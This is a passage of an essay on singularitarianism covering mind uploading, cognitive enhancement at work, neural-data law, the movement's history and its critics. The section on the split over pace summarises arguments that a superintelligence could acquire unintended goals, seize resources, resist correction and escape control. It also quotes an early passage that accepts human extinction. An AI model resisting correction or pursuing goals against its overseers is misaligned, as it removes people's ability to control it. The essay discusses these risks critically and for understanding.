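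Enhancing people in small steps helps, because they can judge each change by values close to those they had before, and can stop. But a long series of acceptable steps can still end somewhere that nobody would have agreed to at the start. Gradual enhancement is also hard to reconcile with the argument that people must merge with machines to avoid being left behind. If they must merge quickly to keep up with machines that improve every few months, they won't have time to live with one enhancement for a decade before choosing the next.

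### Whether an uploaded person survives

Kurzweil expects most human thinking to move eventually into the cloud, and some singularitarians hope to leave the brain behind by uploading their minds. The science of uploading is at an early stage. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each connection behaves.

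Even if a mind were uploaded perfectly, the original person might not survive. Suppose a scanner records Anna's brain without harming her, and a computer then runs a mind with all her memories. Anna is still there, so the upload seems to be somebody else. If the scanner instead destroys her brain as it works, the upload is exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing Anna could turn it into her. Destructive uploading therefore seems to kill the person and replace her with a convincing copy.

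Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Anna's brain each month with electronics that do the same job. She keeps working and talking, and no single operation seems to end her life. After 100 months, her brain is entirely electronic. If she survived every step, she survived the whole process, yet the resulting machine could be the same as the one in the destructive case.

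Kurzweil set out this dilemma in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), he argued that gradual replacement interrupts identity no more than the natural replacement of cells does. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. The body does replace the molecules inside them, but with more of the same kind, not with electronics.

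The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The University of Notre Dame's *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* contrasts the materialist view that the same material thing has to persist with John Locke's view that the right psychological connections have to persist. The table lists the conclusions usually drawn from three views.

| View | What has to continue | Gradual replacement | Copy while the original lives |
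|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The living organism | Anna dies at some stage | Not Anna |
| Psychological | Memories, character and intentions | Anna survives | Two candidates, who can't both be Anna |
| Pattern | The organisation of the mind, in any material | Anna survives | Same pattern in a second individual |

The copy is a serious problem for the psychological view, because Anna and the upload both have the right connections to her past. Defenders often add that a person survives only if no one else has the same connections. But then Anna survives destructive uploading only because the scanner killed her original body, which is a strange thing for survival to depend on. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity.

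The pattern view faces the same problem, and Walker (2011) responds by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If one copy burns, the novel survives. Walker argues that uploading preserves a person as a type but loses the token, and that it may still be worthwhile. That could comfort someone who wants their work to continue or their children to have a parent, but it offers much less to someone who wants to be there themselves.

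Chalmers takes both arguments about Anna seriously and favours gradual uploading. He thinks a person very likely survives if consciousness continues throughout, but he is much less sure that a person survives sudden, destructive uploading. He argues that consciousness would continue during gradual uploading because he finds both alternatives implausible. Experience would either vanish abruptly when surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or fade while the patient went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can still accept that experience would fade, however odd that seems.

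Some transhumanists reject uploading. According to The New Atlantis, one of them, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, argues that people who hope to transfer a mind treat it as a separate thing that can move between bodies, although most transhumanists deny that such a thing exists. Defenders of the pattern view can reply that nothing needs to move, just as nothing moves from one performance of a song to the next. But uploading would then again preserve a type, which Walker's critics find insufficient.

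Agar treats uploading as a bet, since we don't know whether machines can be conscious. If they can't, uploading is death. If they can, an upload has some advantage over a biological person with excellent medicine, but not enough to justify the risk. His argument is sensible for healthy people but much less persuasive for someone dying of a brain disease, who has little to lose.

### Whether more intelligence makes a life better

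Kurzweil promises that merging with machines will make people smarter, funnier, sexier and more creative. The value of some of these qualities depends partly on how much of them other people have. If everyone becomes funnier, audiences will probably expect better jokes. Other abilities, such as understanding mathematics or avoiding serious mistakes, would remain valuable however many people had them.

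Ordinary differences in intelligence provide limited support for enhancement. People with higher intelligence test scores tend to earn more and live longer. But Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, found no correlation between intelligence and happiness among individuals, although countries with higher average scores were happier. Intelligence may therefore benefit people mainly through the societies it helps to build, in which case machines could provide much of the benefit without merging with anyone. Data on the normal human range also can't show what a millionfold increase in intelligence would be like.

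Bostrom and Ord offer a test for people who oppose any increase in intelligence. If raising intelligence would be bad, they ask, would lowering it be good? Anyone who answers no has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Agar's explanation is that people's relationships and projects have grown up around their current abilities. That is a reason to avoid large changes in either direction, but it hardly counts against a better memory. The test works well against objections to moderate enhancement but doesn't settle whether radical enhancement would be bad.

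### Who would steer a merged mind

Kurzweil's argument also assumes that a merged person would remain in charge. He estimates that the brain runs at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, roughly ten million times faster. The brain does a great deal in parallel, so this ratio doesn't measure relative thinking speed, but the biological part would still severely limit the speed of a merged mind. If 1 percent of the work in each decision has to pass through the brain, the merged mind can be at most 100 times faster than the brain alone. A machine with no biological part has no such limit. Chalmers accepts that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological core entirely.

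Kurzweil expects the digital part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, which could check only a tiny fraction of the digital part's work. The person would stay in control only if the digital part reliably did what the biological part wanted. In the same way, a plane passenger can choose the destination without being able to fly, but relies on a pilot who wants to reach the same place. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to control would apply inside the person's own head, so merging can't substitute for solving the problem of control.

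The economic case for merging has a similar weakness. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, teams of a person and a computer could still beat computers alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. If a merged worker's digital part produces 1,000 units of output and the brain adds one, an employer who can run the digital part separately has no reason to pay more than 0.1 percent extra for the brain, and would pay nothing extra if the brain slowed the system down. Almost all of the merged person's income would come from owning the digital part, which could earn as much running in a data centre, with no need for surgery.

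## Human enhancement in the workplace

Employers and workers already make decisions about smaller enhancements, though merging with machines is a distant prospect. Some people take stimulants to stay awake or concentrate. Some factory workers wear exoskeletons, frames that take part of the strain of lifting or holding tools overhead. Drivers and miners wear headbands that track their alertness. These headbands only measure the wearer, but they raise many of the same questions as enhancements because employers use the readings to get safer or better work from the same person. Brain implants for healthy staff may come later.

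When one worker takes a stimulant, colleagues have to compete with that person, and a manager who likes the results may come to expect the same from everyone.

### Secret enhancement and enhancement by order

Workers can enhance themselves without their employer's knowledge, like a surgeon who takes a stimulant before a long operation. Employers can also order enhancement, as an army does when it vaccinates healthy recruits. Such orders can be appalling, as when East German sports officials gave steroids to athletes, including minors, who often didn't know what they were taking.

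A firm may never mention stimulants but set targets that few people can meet without them. The firm then gets the extra work, its employees carry the medical and legal risk, and managers can truthfully deny having asked anyone to take drugs. An employer that discovers secret drug use should therefore examine the workload it sets as well as its employees' conduct.

### How common drug use is, and how well it works

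Secret use of enhancement drugs is hard to count because people have reasons to lie. In a survey of 1,145 surgeons published in 2013, Franke and colleagues found that 8.9 percent admitted using a prescription or illicit drug at least once to improve their thinking. The estimate rose to about 20 percent with randomised response, a method in which chance decides who answers the real question, so no single answer reveals that someone used a drug. Suppose each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 10 from users who tossed tails. Since only half the group tossed tails, those 10 points imply that about a fifth of people have used the drug.

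Schelle and colleagues found that only 1.7 percent of 1,572 students had used prescription drugs without a prescription for cognitive enhancement. Dietz and colleagues, who used randomised response and asked about a broader list of substances, estimated that 20 percent of students had used at least one of them in the past year. Sattler and von dem Knesebeck found that a rising workload predicted misuse of prescription drugs, but only among people already overcommitted to their jobs.

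The drugs do less than many users expect. Roberts and colleagues (2020) found that modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine generally have small effects on healthy people's thinking. *Fit for Work?* (Bloomfield and Dale, 2014) discusses a randomised trial that tested modafinil, normally used to treat narcolepsy, on doctors who had gone a night without sleep. The drug improved their planning and working memory but not their performance on simulated surgery.

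Bloomfield and Dale are mainly interested in how enhancement drugs change what counts as normal work. If a pill makes a 24-hour shift bearable, a hospital has less reason to hire a second doctor, even though a shorter shift would help the first doctor more.

### Two workers and one promotion

Competition can push people to enhance themselves even when nobody orders them to. Suppose Mira and Tom are equally good candidates for a promotion worth 10 to whoever gets it. The expense, side effects and risk of enhancement together amount to a loss of 3. If only one of them enhances, that person gets the promotion. Otherwise, each has an even chance. The table shows Mira's expected payoff in each case.

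| | Tom doesn't enhance | Tom enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Mira doesn't enhance | 5 | 0 |
| Mira enhances | 7 | 2 |

Mira does better by enhancing whatever Tom does. She gets 7 rather than 5 if he doesn't enhance, and 2 rather than 0 if he does. Tom's position is the same, so both enhance and each ends up with 2, when both could have had 5. Their chances of promotion haven't changed, and together they have spent 6. A promise to abstain wouldn't help much, since each would gain 2 by secretly breaking it.

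The result can change if enhancement makes people more productive. Suppose it lets Mira and Tom each produce an extra 5 for the company. The total gain of 10 exceeds the total cost of 6, so enhancement is worthwhile overall. But if the company keeps the whole gain, Mira and Tom still get 2 each. If it passes on half, they get 4.5 each, which is less than the 5 they would get without enhancement. They are better off only if each receives more than 3 of the extra 5.

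A ban works if the expected penalty is greater than 2, the gain from enhancing. If the company catches one user in ten, the penalty must be greater than 20, which is twice the value of the promotion and severe for taking a pill. A ban on exoskeletons is much easier to enforce because everyone can see them.

The company could also narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards. If the winner got 7 and the loser 3, enhancing alone would bring Mira 4 instead of 5, so she would have no reason to do it.

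The example also assumes that enhancement decides the contest. At a cost of 3, enhancement is worthwhile only if it raises the user's chance of winning from 50 percent to more than 80 percent, which today's drugs probably don't do for most jobs. However, people act on the effect they expect, and they often expect too much. If the cost were only 0.5, a 56 percent chance of winning would be enough.

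### Consent when a job is at stake

Nobody ordered Mira or Tom to enhance, but neither could realistically refuse. An employer's request puts more direct pressure on workers, who may fear losing their jobs. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) calls freely given consent "highly unlikely" where power is so unequal, and concludes that consent shouldn't be a legal basis for automated monitoring of workers. It also reports that computer programmes monitor the performance of 26.5 percent of EU workers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *AB 1883* (2026) similarly starts from the presumption that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for a job.

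Consent should still carry some weight, because some workers want these devices. A lorry driver who once fell asleep at the wheel may welcome a fatigue alarm. Her consent means more if she can refuse without penalty, and if the alarm wakes her without sending a record to her manager.

LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes reports that a Chinese power company sent workers home or took them off critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats. The sensor maker Emotiv told LAist that Dell had experimented with using brain data to personalise break schedules, and SAP to personalise training. Alexander Kies, who studies workplace neurotechnology at RWTH Aachen University, expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and then use the data for management decisions. Workers would then find it hard to tell whether the monitoring was meant to protect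 them or control them.

Nita Farahany of Duke University, who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, fears that monitored workers may avoid even thinking about things such as joining a union. Current devices can't reliably read such thoughts, but workers could censor themselves if they believed the devices could.

### Safety, refusal and disability

A drug that is a reasonable treatment can be a poor enhancement. The University of Twente's *Technologies to improve human performance raise ethical concerns* (2022) gives the example of amphetamine, which helps people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) control their symptoms but can cause anxiety and mood swings. A healthy person who takes it to concentrate accepts these risks without having a disorder to treat.

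It can also be unclear who is to blame when an enhanced worker causes an accident. In 2002 an American fighter pilot who had taken amphetamines supplied by the air force mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. His lawyers blamed the pills, but the air force denied that they were a factor. An employer that orders or rewards an enhancement can hardly treat its side effects as the worker's private business. Brain-controlled equipment would make blame harder to assign, because an attacker could take over the connection and make it look as though the user had acted.

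Refusing enhancement can also affect other people. If a safe drug clearly reduced surgical errors, patients would have a strong argument that tired surgeons should take it. No current drug meets that standard, and hospitals can reduce tiredness by changing the rota.

Some people can't enhance even if they want to. Suppose Tom has a heart condition that raises his cost from 3 to 8. Enhancing would then leave him worse off whatever Mira did, so only she enhances, and she gets 7 while he gets 0. The same happens if he can't afford the enhancement. Santa Clara University's *The brain is the next platform* warns that if enhanced performance becomes the baseline in an industry, workers without access to the tools will struggle to keep up. McCredie (2012), in *Do we need enhancement?*, wondered whether people might soon list their cognitive enhancements on their CVs. An employer can remove the price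 barrier by providing the tools to everyone, but some workers would still be unable to enhance for health reasons.

For some disabled people, the same technology makes work possible. LAist describes a headset from Cognixion that lets people with ALS email and message colleagues using head movements, eye movements and brain signals. An employer may have good reason to supply one, but offering support can also put pressure on a worker to accept it. American disability law doesn't require anyone to accept an accommodation (a change that helps a disabled person do a job), but a worker who refuses one they need, and can't do the essential parts of the job without it, may lose the law's protection. That rule is tolerable when the accommodation is a screen reader, but would be much harsher if it were brain surgery.

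### The law on neural data

Neural data is information obtained by measuring nervous system activity. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports that five American states had passed laws to protect it by mid-2026: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) explains that such laws mostly extend consumer privacy law, so they chiefly protect people who buy and use the devices that collect it. No comprehensive federal privacy law fills the gap. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos) notes that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case.

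Consent is the weak point of several state laws on neural data. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that Connecticut generally lets companies process neural data if doing so is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly agrees. Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) explains that Montana bars businesses from giving a person's neural data to their employer without express consent. Montana's rule stops secret sharing but doesn't help an applicant who has to sign a consent form to be considered for a job.

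Newer rules restrict employers directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaked drafts of the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission plans to present the act on 15 December and may still change it.

| Rule | Status | What it bars employers from doing | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
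| California AB 1883 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer emotions | Some aircraft, space and defence work; possibly safety |
| EU AI Act | Law | Using AI to infer workers' emotions | Medical and safety grounds |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | Leaked drafts | Using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state | Specific purposes set out in national law |

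California's ban has no exception for workers who consent, which avoids the problem of pressured consent. Its safety clause is less clear. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they don't do what the law prohibits. This could mean that a fatigue headband is legal because its purpose is safety, or illegal because it collects neural data. Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026), an employment law firm's analysis, seems to favour the stricter reading. The firm also points out that the penalty of up to $500 per violation could add up. For a company with headbands on 200 drivers, the maximum would be $100,000 if each driver counted as one violation, but $25 million if each of a driver's 250 shifts did.

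The strict reading could also create legal problems for an employer that supplies a Cognixion headset, since the law has no explicit exception for assistive devices. The employer could argue that the headset serves the worker and isn't surveillance. The EU drafts handle this better because they name integrating disabled workers as a possible reason for an exception. But they also mention tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings, and a manager would also want a measure of focus to judge productivity.

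All these laws depend on what counts as neural data, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* shows that definitions vary from state to state. California's new law excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a camera that detects tiredness from drooping eyelids doesn't collect neural data under that law. Farahany says that keystrokes, heart rate and social media activity currently reveal more about workers than brain data does, so a law limited to brain data leaves employers with the more informative sources.

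### What happens to an implant when the job ends

Workers can take off a headband or an exoskeleton at the end of a shift, but they would need surgery to return a brain implant when they leave the job. Employers don't yet offer implants to healthy staff, but medical trials show what can go wrong. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. When the company behind it ran out of money, surgeons removed the device, although she wanted to keep it.

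An implant provided by an employer could make it harder for a worker to leave her job. Suppose losing the device would cost her the equivalent of $20,000 in surgery, risk and lost ability, and a rival firm offers her $15,000 more in total. She would be better off staying, and her employer would know it. A fair contract would therefore have to settle in advance who owns the implant, who maintains it, who pays for its removal and who keeps the data.

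Laws about neural data cover only the last of these. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes a 2025 UNESCO recommendation that covers devices from design to disposal. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the recommendation, which isn't binding, urges governments to prevent misuse in employment.

### Opdebeeck's objection

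Drawing on Habermas, Opdebeeck (2017) argues in *The Challenge of Transhumanism in Business* that science and technology become a problem only when technical models, which treat people as things, spread into management and gain power over how people understand themselves. Better contracts and privacy laws wouldn't resolve this objection. He proposes instead keeping the sphere of technology distinct from the sphere of the human person.

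Suppose a headband scores a worker's focus at 62 out of 100 on a day when she is grieving or sitting through a pointless meeting. A manager who relies on the score sees a performance problem to correct with a break, a pill or a warning. If the worker comes to see her day the same way, she may stop asking whether the meeting was worth attending. This could happen even if the score were accurate, she had agreed to wear the headband and nobody else saw the data.

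Defenders of enhancement reply that voluntary use can let people do more. Card and colleagues studied a man with ALS who speaks through a brain implant and kept a full-time job with its help. An exoskeleton might likewise let a builder with a bad back keep working. Neither has to see himself as a machine. Keeping technology and the person strictly apart would be little use to someone like the man with ALS.

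The reply is convincing when the user chooses the purpose, as the man with ALS does when he decides what to say. It is weaker for the focus score, because the employer chooses what to measure and what counts as good. Opdebeeck's objection is also hard to test, and managers used stopwatches to judge workers long before anyone could measure brain activity. Brain sensors would extend that practice to states of mind that workers have so far been able to keep private.

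## The singularitarian movement and its critics

Ideas about runaway intelligence, abundance and merging with machines first spread through a small network of mailing lists, conferences and non-profit organisations. Some people in that network later founded or funded the companies now trying to build superintelligence, while others want governments to stop those companies.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

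The network began with the Extropians, who named themselves after "extropy", a term they used for the opposite of entropy. More (1998) defines extropy in *The Extropian Principles* as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City, California, who had no patience with talk of finite resources. The Extropy Institute lists events in seven of the twelve years from 1994 to 2005. The group was small but well connected. In the critical essay *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel says its magazine had several thousand subscribers and counts Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the well-known names behind the movement.

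Yudkowsky adopted the Extropians' optimism and focused it on one project. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach a singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins.

*The Singularitarian Principles* of the same year told adherents what the project asked of them. Besides activism and a willingness to share humanity's fate, Yudkowsky listed five attitudes that he expected most singularitarians to hold, though nobody had to accept them all:

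- Apotheosis: hope for endless life and growth for every human being, while accepting that this may be impossible.
- Solidarity: treat an early singularity as humanity's best chance of survival.
- Intelligence: value intelligence above any ideology, including singularitarianism, and stay able to laugh at the cause.
- Independence: pursue the singularity as a personal goal, without leaders, and carry on even if every other singularitarian dies.
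- Nonsuppression: don't try to ban or regulate other people's technologies.

Nonsuppression was the most demanding principle in practice. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would lead to a short global war, yet he still opposed banning it. He argued that a ban would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, that regulation of one technology would spread to AI, and that enthusiasts for rival technologies would waste their efforts sabotaging one another.

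Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky went further. He wrote that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might reasonably share the goal of creating it, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person, but the passage is still part of the movement's history, and critics have good reason to quote it.

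### The Singularity Summits

In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. It ran every year until 2012. The organisers invited sceptics as well as believers, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006 and the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2012. According to the LessWrong post *The Singularity Wars*, the summit was the institute's main publicity tool, because well-known speakers gave it credibility whether or not they shared its views.

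The summits also brought together people who later built AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in 2012. By 2023 the institute had been warning about AI for two decades, and its warnings had helped lead people to work on it. That year Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

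In December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a company that taught executives, announced that it had bought the summit, along with the institute's brand and web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help pay for technical research. A month later the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explaining that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name (MIRI, 2013).

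### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis had the idea for Singularity University after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, and pitched it to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008. The university opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley, as a non-profit that would apply fast-improving technologies to poverty, disease and other large problems. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the first class would have about 40 students. By 2012 its corporate partners included Google, Cisco, GE, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk.

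In 2012 Higher Ed Dive reported that the leaders of Singularity University were considering a for-profit model. They chose to make it a benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for its owners but must also pursue a public benefit. Singularity University says its money comes from partners, contributors, memberships, programmes and events. It is not accredited as a university.

The fee figures come from Scientific American's *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* and Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*.

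| Year | Programme | Length | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Summer programme | Nine weeks | $25,000 |
| 2012 | Executive programme | Seven days | Up to $12,000 |
| 2019 | Executive programme | One week | $14,500 |
| 2019 | Startup programme, successor to the summer programme | Two three-week sessions | $30,000 |
| 2027 | Executive programme | Five days | $15,900 |

The price of a day on the executive programme has nearly doubled since 2012, from about $1,700 to about $3,200, without adjusting for inflation. A full group of 120 people brings in $1.9 million.

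The singularity has almost disappeared from the university's teaching. The coming executive programme advertises about two dozen sessions on subjects such as energy, transport, finance and food. One covers longer lifespans and merging minds with machines, but none of the descriptions mentions superintelligence. *The Singularity Wars* reports that Yudkowsky calls this kind of work "technoyay". A commenter on the post defends the university, arguing that Kurzweil's singularity results from accelerating change, so a school that helps people contribute to that change is doing singularity work.

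Kurzweil's thesis survives mainly in marketing. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* opens with his figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century and adds that "Ray Kurzweil did the math". A manager can learn a lot from a good survey of new technology even if the figure is wrong. But thousands of executives have now taken a course based on a disputed forecast that it treats as settled, where nobody had much reason to argue with it.

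Google stopped supporting one of the company's key programmes in 2017. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that the chief executive was leaving and that about 60 people would lose their jobs, after the company had faced several years of allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Some former students called the programmes over-hyped, while many others credited them with broadening their thinking. The company now claims more than 15,000 alumni.

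### The split over pace

People who agree that superintelligence is possible are now completely divided over whether to build it soon. Yudkowsky at first expected a superintelligence to discover the right values for itself, but he gave up that belief and spent years looking for ways to make one safe. By 2023 his institute, MIRI, had concluded that this research was going too slowly, and it began campaigning for an international halt to development.

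In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read off what goals the system has acquired. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligence might likewise end up with goals that nobody intended, and it would have reason to take the resources people depend on and to resist correction. They add that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty under which nobody could run more than a handful of advanced chips without international monitoring.

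Critics answer that the comparison with evolution is too pessimistic because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model during training, test it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system too weak to escape control reveal little about one strong enough to do so. The two sides disagree about whether safety methods that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones.

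Another group wants to speed up technological development. Its best-known text is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which calls for deliberate acceleration to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Andreessen argues that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he likens this to murder. Yudkowsky had already made much of this case in the *Principles* in 2000, where he opposed delay because 150,000 people die every day and bans because they hand technology to outlaws.

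The deaths that a safe superintelligence could prevent are a serious reason not to delay it. About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which is 0.7 percent of everyone alive. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end nearly all of these deaths and that an unsafe one would kill everybody. Counting only people now alive, and each life equally, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If a year of safety research could remove a tenth of the risk, waiting would be justified at a risk of 20 percent, where the reduction is 2 points, but not at 1 percent, where it is 0.1 points. A far smaller reduction would justify waiting if future generations also count.

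Bostrom took up the same trade-off in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he finds that people now alive should often accept a considerable risk. But the comparison leaves out consent, because most of the people whose lives are at stake, unlike a surgical patient, have no say in the decision.

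The leading AI companies stand between these camps, since they are building superintelligence and also say it could be catastrophic. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and expected the change to feel manageable, because people quickly get used to each new ability. His plan was to solve the alignment problem, making sure that AI systems do what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also predicted that systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026. This year's mathematical results support that prediction, but they don't show that the transition will be gentle, because that depends on solving the alignment problem, which hasn't been done.

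Company leaders were no less dramatic in 2026. In January Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "we have entered the Singularity". The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Anthropic continued to build more capable models. The usual justification is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be somebody careful. This resembles Yudkowsky's early argument that a superintelligence should arrive before a superweapon, and it has the same weakness, because each careful company that joins the race gives the others a reason to hurry.

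Few of these people call themselves singularitarians. The futurist David Wood does, and he says in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that the word is on his business card.

### The religious reading

Many critics see singularitarianism as a technological version of religion. The novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for the singularity, "the rapture for nerds", refers to the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan, who spoke at the 2008 summit, wrote the same year that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published in Scientific American, he names Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as intelligent people whose beliefs he finds preposterous.

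In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci finds three features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others. The writers feel alienated from the present world, expect a radically better one to replace it soon, and expect people to enter that world in purified bodies. Kurzweil's account fits this pattern well. He considers biological bodies frail, dates the singularity to 2045 and expects minds to move into better hardware. Yudkowsky's early writing fits less neatly. Under the heading "Apotheosis", he held out the possibility of life "without bound, without end" and described himself as working to end all the world's suffering permanently, but he accepted that such a future might be unattainable and wrote that it could "never be a promise". The newer warnings of extinction also have a religious parallel in small groups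 that believe the end is coming and plead with everyone else to repent.

Singularitarianism also differs from religious belief in an apocalypse. No god or moral law guarantees the outcome, and people have to bring it about by engineering. Religious apocalypses usually separate the righteous from the wicked, whereas Yudkowsky denied in the *Principles* that anyone's fate would depend on their convictions. Singularitarians also make claims that others can check, such as Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, and Yudkowsky reversed his position on speed when he came to think his reasoning was wrong. But religious groups also adjust their prophecies, and Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 while changing what he expects to happen then, which narrows this last difference.

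Even if the forecast perfectly matched the form of a religious prophecy, that would not refute it. In 1940, a prediction that one bomb would soon destroy a city in a flash of light would have sounded like scripture, but it was correct because the physics was correct. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on facts such as the returns to research, which forecasters' hopes don't change.

The resemblance is still a good reason to check for wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he would probably need his own predictions about life extension to come true to see the singularity. If people generally made such forecasts because they hoped to escape death, they would tend to predict human-level AI toward the end of their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 with 95 predictions and found no such tendency. More than a third of the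 predictions placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That pattern suggests guesswork more than faith, but guesswork is also a reason to doubt the forecasts.

Geraci also argues that the promise of transcendence helps researchers win money and prestige. This argument is stronger because it would hold even if the forecast were true.

### The TESCREAL critique

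In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize singularitarianism on political grounds, treating it as one of seven related ideologies behind the race to build AGI. The others are transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism (a similar vision of expansion into space), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres trace all seven to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

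As evidence that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics, they cite the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. They also point to people who connect the ideologies. Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to develop longtermism, while Yudkowsky founded both the Singularity Institute and the rationalist community.

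The critics' most damaging evidence concerns attitudes to intelligence. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. A 2002 paper of his lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the threats to humanity's future. *The Extropian Creed* reproduces an exchange in which Moravec tells an interviewer that he would compare the poorest people in society to failed lines of reptiles.

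Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power and harms people now, including badly paid data workers and people treated unfairly by biased systems. They want developers to build systems with defined purposes, because engineers can test such systems. That recommendation has merits that don't depend on the history.

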